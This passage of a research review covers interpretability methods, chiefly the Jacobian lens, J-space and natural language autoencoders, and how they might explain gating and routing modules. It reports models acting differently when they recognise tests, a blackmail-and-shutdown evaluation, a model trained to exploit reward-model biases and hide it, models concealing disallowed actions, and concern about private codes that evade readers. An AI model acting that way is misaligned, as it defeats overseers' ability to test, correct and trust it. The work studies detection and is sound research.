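Both studies start from directions or properties that the researchers chose. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) instead looks for the directions that make a model likely to produce each word in its vocabulary. Its method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), refines the logit lens by replacing the later layers with their average linear effect rather than skipping them.

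A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. In this case, it records how much each number in the final layer's activation changes when a number in an earlier activation changes slightly. The matrix depends on the prompt, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation h from layer ℓ, they compute

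lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Sorting the results gives a ranked list of words. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this method would be the logit lens, which uses the same output matrix W_U and normalisation.

Averaging over prompts separates what a direction generally represents from its effect in a single prompt. Suppose that strengthening a direction raises the score of "France" by 1 in each of three prompts. It also raises one other word by 2 in each prompt: "Paris" in the first, "French" in the second and "Europe" in the third. On average, "France" gains 1 and each of the other words gains about 0.67. The lens uses these averages, so it ranks "France" first even though a different word gained more in each prompt.

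The readouts often contain intermediate results that appear in neither the prompt nor the response. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the ranking first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. The tuned lens is less useful here because it tends to skip to the answer.

The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Recognisable concepts appear from about 38% of the way through the layers, and from about 92% the readouts mainly show the next word. The early layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or the linear approximation may fail that far from the output.

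An experiment that did not use the lens suggests that something does change around layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers the activation changed gradually, while from about layer 38 it switched abruptly from one country to the other. But this doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could express.

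### The J-space

The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction, which is a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions may be able to produce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as everything that a small number of the directions can produce with positive strengths:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k

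They usually allow at most 25 directions. This works like a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary already has a word attached to every entry.

In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active beyond what a random set would explain. Together, they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what a random set of the same size explains. A short list of words therefore leaves out most of what varies in an activation. The share these directions explain depends on the vocabulary and the limit on the number of directions, so it does not measure a physically separate part of the network.

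### Swapping concepts

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by swapping the strengths of two of them, leaving everything perpendicular to both unchanged. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle-layer readouts, and swapping it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

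Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the animal to compute the answer. If the spider direction simply contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Changing a model's words by editing directions that the researchers chose for their effect on words is not surprising. The stronger evidence comes from vectors that they measured without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about a concept. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, then swapped each part separately in Sonnet 4.5:

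| What they swapped | New item among the top five when naming a choice | Intended answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the measured vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space strengths held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the variance of the vectors in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. The rest of each vector had some influence on reasoning, but most of that influence disappeared when the researchers kept the new concept from entering the J-space at later layers.

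One direction can also affect several kinds of answer. Swapping the directions for "France" and "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model named. Across 16 question templates about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures involved concepts whose directions had been only weakly active, so the model may represent those concepts in ways that single tokens do not capture.

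### Tasks that survive ablation

The model can do many tasks without the strongest part of the J-space. In one set of experiments, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except directions for words the model was already likely to produce next. Removing them over the widest range reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near-perfect to near zero. The model's ability to judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice exam questions and find answers in a passage was almost unaffected. Its performance on translation, analogies and summaries fell well below that of an unmodified smaller model, Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, which reduced its need to hold intermediate results internally.

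A more selective test used passages in Spanish. When "Spanish" was swapped with "French" in its internal state, Sonnet 4.5 said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts during all these tasks, so a concept that appears in a readout is not necessarily one the model is using for the current task.

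Some models can also name a concept that researchers have inserted. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that its activations might contain an implanted thought, and they wrote the start of its reply, which claimed that it had detected one. Without an inserted concept, the model was most likely to name the thought as "elephant", which the lens had already found while the model was reading the prompt. When the researchers added the direction for "lightning" during the prompt, the model named lightning instead. An earlier internal state can therefore determine a later report. The experiment doesn't show that the model could tell on its own that anything had changed, because the researchers supplied the claim of detection.

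### Control signals that the lens may miss

An experiment on line breaks is the most relevant to allocation modules. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with different tasks:

| Task | Number words in the readouts | Effect of swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties |
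|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line break stayed in the same place |
| Give the line's length | At 20 positions | Answer changed from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | At still more positions | Answer changed from F to S |

The same pattern held across 11 passages. The count affects where the line breaks without appearing in the J-space, but it does appear there when the model has to state the count or use it in an unfamiliar way.

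A router or halting gate is more like the line break than the questions. It reads the state through fixed weights each time it runs, so its input doesn't have to be in a form that later layers can turn into a word. Gurnee and colleagues measured at least 90% of the variance outside the J-space, and a gate could respond to a single direction there. They also found that the sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and low-level bookkeeping, and we might expect a record of completed computation to be among such features.

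However, the J-lens can reveal some kinds of control. While Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the readouts included "halfway" and "done". When it had to repeat or change its previous choice, they included "repeat" or "switch", and swapping these two directions reversed its decision. J-lens directions in early layers also help a model avoid a word. When the researchers removed a concept's direction from those layers, the model became about five times as likely to mention the concept after being told to avoid it, but it could still name the concept when asked.

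Researchers could measure how much the lens leaves out for a particular gate by removing the part of the state outside the J-space and counting how many of the gate's decisions change, the same method used for a sparse autoencoder's error. They could also apply the lens to the gate's weights to see whether the gate responds to any recognisable words.

The averaging used in the lens might also work with the gate's output instead of the vocabulary. In a looped model, researchers could average the effect of a small change in an early state on the gate's input several loops later. This would give a direction that generally makes the network stop sooner, without requiring a word for it. They would still have to find out what moves the state along that direction.

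### The limits of a list of words

The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" next to each other, but a reader has to recognise that they form one concept. A list of tokens also leaves out relations. It could include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them. Gurnee and colleagues report that some readouts make no sense even in the middle layers, and they don't know whether these are noise or concepts nobody has recognised.

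The linear approximation also limits the lens. If a direction makes the model continue in one kind of context and stop in another, with equal strength, its average effect is zero. The lens would then miss it, even though it matters in every case. An allocation signal could easily work like this if the same state requires different actions at different points in a computation.

Some of the noise in early layers comes from the method. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) changes how errors propagate when computing the Jacobians, and reports clearer early readouts and some relevant concepts that the original lens missed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) build on this with the J++ lens. They sort each layer's activations into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, these weights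 mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. A filter also removes spurious words.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps in reasoning more reliably than either earlier version, though their short update gives no figures. The lens still uses a single linear map at each layer to produce a ranking of tokens, so states without a name remain a problem. Selecting clusters for good readouts could make this worse if a cluster's readout looks poor because no word matches its content.

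The original lens may also work less well on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) found that it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. In the first nine layers, the lens ranked the correct answer between 405th and 12,717th. The replication computed the Jacobians from at most 150 text sequences, while the original study used about 1,000 prompts, but going from 30 to 150 sequences had made almost no difference. The result is a good reason to check the lens on known intermediate steps before applying it to a new model.

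### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space using global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and makes a small selection of information available to all of them. They compare the J-space's function with this selection but take no position on whether language models have conscious experience.

Two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory responded at Anthropic's invitation. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see strong parallels in how the model can report the J-space's contents, reuse them in different tasks and do routine processing without them. They also identify several differences:

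- In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and in competition with other information. The experiment with mixed country names suggests something similar, but they do not consider it fully demonstrated.
- Human working memory holds about three or four items, compared with 25 active directions in the J-space. But many of those directions describe the same thing. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.
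- Feedback loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace, while a standard transformer passes information through its layers once. Dehaene and Naccache think that successive layers and tokens could partly make up for this.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about whether the J-space is one mechanism. They accept that the model has representations it can report and use flexibly. But a workspace would also need shared processes that control what enters it and how its contents affect the rest of the network. The J-lens selects directions with broad effects on future words, so it could pick out representations that have little else in common.

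Attention heads provide some evidence for a shared process. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that preferentially copy J-space content between positions. Disabling the top 1% of heads by this measure cut the rate at which the model named an inserted concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not lower the rate. Disabling the top heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because these heads might copy only parts of the J-space. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) considers the lens useful even if the comparison with a workspace is wrong, and warns against reading too much into explanations offered after the results.

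The most important unknown about allocation modules is what selects information for the J-space. The line-length experiment is a good place to look, because the same count enters the J-space for one task but not for another. Researchers could copy the output of one attention head at a time from a run in which the model is asked for the count into a run in which it only continues the passage. If number words then appeared in the readouts, that head would be part of the selection mechanism.

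## Translating internal states into sentences

The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words, but the list does not show how the words relate to one another. Sentences can express those relations, so some researchers train a language model to describe a whole activation in prose, without first breaking the activation into dictionary features, neurons or pieces of weights. The descriptions are easy to read, but they do not explain how the network computes anything. Over the past year, two leading interpretability teams have decided to put more effort into partial but useful answers than into a complete account of a network's mechanisms.

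### Why two teams moved away from full reverse-engineering

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of priorities in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that progress towards it, including their own, had disappointed them. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour the team cared about most, that of large models acting over many steps. Models had also begun to do things worth studying directly, such as behaving differently in tests.

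The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring success by reconstruction error and sparsity, but could not tell how much a somewhat lower error mattered. They learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few dictionary features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda adds that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but did worse than linear probes and steering vectors when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Researchers studying allocation modules usually don't know the concept in advance, so this result is less discouraging for work on these modules than for the field as a whole.

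The team's favourite example of useful work needed very little understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%.

In reply to the post, one reader objects that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton could not have planned for the uses of mechanics before inventing it. Nanda and colleagues accept that ambitious reverse-engineering might still succeed. Their argument is about where the next researcher would do the most good, so it is not evidence that networks have no readable parts.

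A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar shift, with more emphasis on urgency. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know why. Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

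### Models that answer questions about activations

One way to translate an activation into sentences is to train a language model to answer questions about it. The researcher inserts the activation into the model's input as if it were a word, then adds a question such as "What language is this text in?" Meta-models, LatentQA and activation oracles all work roughly like this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models have some ability to do this without training but do it much better with it.

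The training examples need answers that somebody already knows. One dataset consists of conversations that contain an instruction, such as a request for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, paired with questions about what the assistant will do next. The instruction determines the right answer. Researchers can therefore train only on properties they know how to plant, and they have to hope that the model generalises to others. The most interesting properties of an allocation module are likely to be ones that nobody knows how to plant.

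Asking questions also creates problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings could shift scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a rationale about memorable brand names. A question can also suggest a plausible answer. If a researcher asks whether an activation represents the user as Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" without using the activation.

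### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions and no answer key. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, build one from two copies of the model under study, which they call the target:

1. They run the target on ordinary text and save the activation h at one middle-to-late layer, scaled to length one.
2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt in which h replaces the embedding of one token. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
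3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced h, receives only z. A learned linear map with an offset turns its state at the last token into ĥ, an attempt to rebuild h.

Training tries to make the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² small. A sparse autoencoder minimises a similar error, but here the information has to pass through text. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

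FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always returning h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

An unprepared verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a supervised stage called the warm start. They cut texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

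Opus 4.5 is given the text but not the activation when it writes the summaries, so the verbalizer first learns to write one model's guesses about what another represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries (short paragraphs with topic headings), at least, persists through the rest of training.

After the warm start, both copies train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it produces discrete words, which do not change gradually as its weights change. For the open models they released, the researchers sample several descriptions of the same activation and compare the reconstruction errors. If four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, training makes the description with the 0.20 error more likely and the one with the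 0.30 error less likely. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

The FVE rises roughly logarithmically with the number of training steps, reaching 0.6–0.8 in the NLAs the researchers evaluated. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, but some gains were small. On a classification test, Opus 4.6's score rose only from 83% to 86%, so nearly all of that ability came from the warm start.

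### Editing a description

Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line that ended in "rabbit". The description of its state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. To find out whether this part of the state affected the rhyme, the researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and changed the state at that one position:

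h → h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖

At strengths α of 0.5 or more, the model no longer rhymed with "rabbit". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the target, but weaker evidence that the verbalizer detected a plan in the activation. With α at 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation, and a direction made from a text about mice might promote "mouse" at almost any position. Adding the same vector at a position whose description never mentioned a rhyme would show how much of the effect depends on the plan. Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the plan, but not in Opus 4.6.

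An experiment with rewards is less open to this objection. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions of one token in the formula, and added the resulting direction at that token. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction. Promoting the words in the description would not explain this result, because the edit did not add the word "odd" to the text. But the behaviour is brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

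### A model that answered in Russian

NLAs have been most convincing as a source of hypotheses that researchers check by other methods. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

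The researchers examined five such transcripts, each with a different foreign language. In all five, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

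A supervised oracle could have confirmed that the state represented Russian, but only if somebody had thought to ask. The training data also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the verbalizer being accurate. Finding faulty examples there doesn't prove that they caused every language switch, but retraining without them would test this more directly.

An NLA can also help narrow down why a model behaved as it did. In one case, a code tool had been rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubt that it had planned to deceive. A separate analysis using sparse autoencoders supported the claim that the model calculated the answer early,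 since features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while it read the problem.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail the engineer over an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test, but a description of its internal state included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

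To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, described the activation at each, and had a language model check the descriptions for references to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if any description contained one. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, the rate was 16% for transcripts from a test of destructive coding actions and 26% for those from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was less than 1% for ordinary conversations. It exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output.

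These rates depend heavily on the rule for counting. If each description had a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, independently of the others, the share of transcripts counted as aware would be

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

Neighbouring states are not independent, but the example shows that a rate of 26% can come from very few descriptions. The researchers recommend using the rates only to compare conditions. In the blackmail test, awareness appeared less often in the method's descriptions than in the written reasoning, and even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit remark about a test often did not mention it.

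A description may also contain the verbalizer's inference rather than the target's. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might recognise a benchmark from the topic and format encoded in the activation, even if the target had not represented it as a test. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate of mentions of testing or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations where the researchers tried this, but it also changed the topic and format. Their steering experiment is more informative: adding a direction associated with being tested raised the rate in all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The increase could mean only that the verbalizer can detect the added direction, but the decrease suggests that the original mentions depended on something already in the target's state.

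### An auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an investigator find a hidden motive. Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. An auditing agent, run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

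Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them. NLAs did not help agents find significantly more of the habits themselves. In a typical success, the agent noticed an odd habit and then found descriptions that linked it to known biases of reward models.

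This is a real improvement, although the agents still failed about six times out of seven. Three details of the experiment affect what we can conclude from it:

- The verbalizer was a copy of the misaligned model. Its weights therefore contained traces of the invented documents, and it could have supplied the connecting idea itself when an activation mentioned chocolate. Starting the verbalizer from a version that had never seen the documents would test this.
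- The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an investigator of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
- The researchers changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internal states. This was reasonable, since the older rules undervalued such evidence, but it favours tools that produce it.

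An NLA did not help when the agents could search only the pretraining data, which included the invented documents, because they usually found those documents quickly without it. When they could also search the data from later training, they mostly looked there instead and did worse overall. In that setting, an NLA raised their success rate.

### False details and readable prose

The descriptions contained many false statements. For the carrot couplet, one included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a source the text did not mention. Broad claims about a text's subject were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject.

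The loss helps explain this pattern, because naming a king from the right dynasty may lead the reconstructor to nearly the right activation even if the text never mentions that king. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the details did not become more accurate as FVE rose.

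Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the same verbalizer writes every description, so its biases can recur too. They tested it only on claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether it works as well for claims about what the model is computing.

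The loss doesn't require readable text either. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. Even with the warm start, the writing got steadily worse. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which the choice of words carries information that a human reader would miss. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning.

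A more basic problem is that the input text itself may be the easiest description to reconstruct the activation from. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's own layers, so it could recompute much of the activation from the original text. The verbalizer can't copy a long context in full because its descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens, but it does quote some sentences. A description can therefore score well by summarising the input, without mentioning anything the model computed from it.

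### Small directions with large effects

The loss counts every direction in proportion to its variance, while a halting gate or a router may depend on a direction that hardly varies. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, and a gate reads a direction with a variance of only 0.1. The gate stops on half of all inputs, depending on the sign of that one number. Three NLAs might then compare as follows:

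| What the NLA recovers | FVE | Gate decisions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the other variance, none of the gate's direction | 0.699 | 50% (chance) |
| 70% of the other variance, all of the gate's direction | 0.700 | 100% |
| 71% of the other variance, none of the gate's direction | 0.709 | 50% (chance) |

Training would reward the last of these more than the one that explains the gate perfectly. A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 leaves 300 times as much variance unexplained as the gate's direction contains, so a good overall score doesn't show that a description explains the gate. A description might still predict some of the gate's decisions, because the gate's direction could be correlated with the subject of the text, but such a match would be accidental and could fail on other texts.

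This may affect routers less. A router's row for each expert seems to accumulate activations of the tokens that expert has processed, so it should have components along directions in which activations vary a lot. The choice between two close experts can still depend on a small difference between their rows.

Scaling every activation to length one also discards its original length. If a gate reads the state without normalising it first, a longer vector can push the gate further towards stopping, and the description cannot capture that difference.

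### Training a translator for a gate or a router

The most direct remedy is to change the loss so that it also measures what the module would do with the rebuilt state. For a gate with weights w, it could be

‖h − ĥ‖² + μ(w·h − w·ĥ)²

where μ sets how much the gate's direction counts. If errors along that direction counted 100 times as much in the example above, the NLA that recovers the gate would score 0.73 and the one with slightly better coverage of everything else would score 0.65. For a router, the extra term could compare the weights that the router gives each expert when it reads h and when it reads ĥ.

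This change gives the verbalizer a new way to reduce the loss without explaining what a gate responds to. A gate's input is a single number, so a description can convey it with "likely to stop", or even with a consistent choice between two synonyms. To detect this, researchers would have to remove statements about stopping, paraphrase the rest, and test whether the reconstructed state still leads to the right decision.

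The summaries used to warm-start the verbalizer need different material too. In a looped model such as Ouro, the text is the same after every loop, so a summary of the text cannot distinguish loop 1 from loop 3. Researchers could add facts they can compute, such as how many loops have run, whether the top-ranked word has changed and how confident the prediction is. This would teach the verbalizer to write about the computation as well as the text, but it would also bias the verbalizer towards explanations people already have. Other explanations may have no ordinary words, as with AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts. Small looped models may also write too poorly to describe their own states. The verbalizer would then have to start from a stronger model and learn to read an unfamiliar kind of activation.

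After training, the main test would be to feed the rebuilt state to the gate and count how often its decision changes. Most tokens in Ouro exit at the same loop as the token before them, so high agreement alone is weak evidence. A useful baseline would give each token the description of another token at the same loop. Researchers could then edit one claim in a description, for example from "the top word has settled" to "the top word is still changing", and check whether the gate's exit probability falls by more than it does after an irrelevant edit of similar size. Such edits matter because an NLA describes what a state contains, which can include information the module doesn't use. For the toy module, a perfect description would mention both difficulty and length without showing that only length affects the decision.

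The computation required would limit the scale of these tests. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every state of a 1,000-token text over four loops would take about 2 million tokens. A mixture-of-experts model has a router in most or all of its layers, and each NLA reads only one layer, so covering all the routers would require many NLAs. Training one NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

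An easier first step would be to test the method on a gate whose rule is already known, as in the auditing game. Researchers could train a small looped model whose gate depends on a property they choose, such as the number of unclosed brackets, and give the NLA no examples that mention it. If the descriptions mentioned brackets, and editing the count changed the gate's decision, researchers would have some reason to trust the method on a gate whose rule nobody knows.
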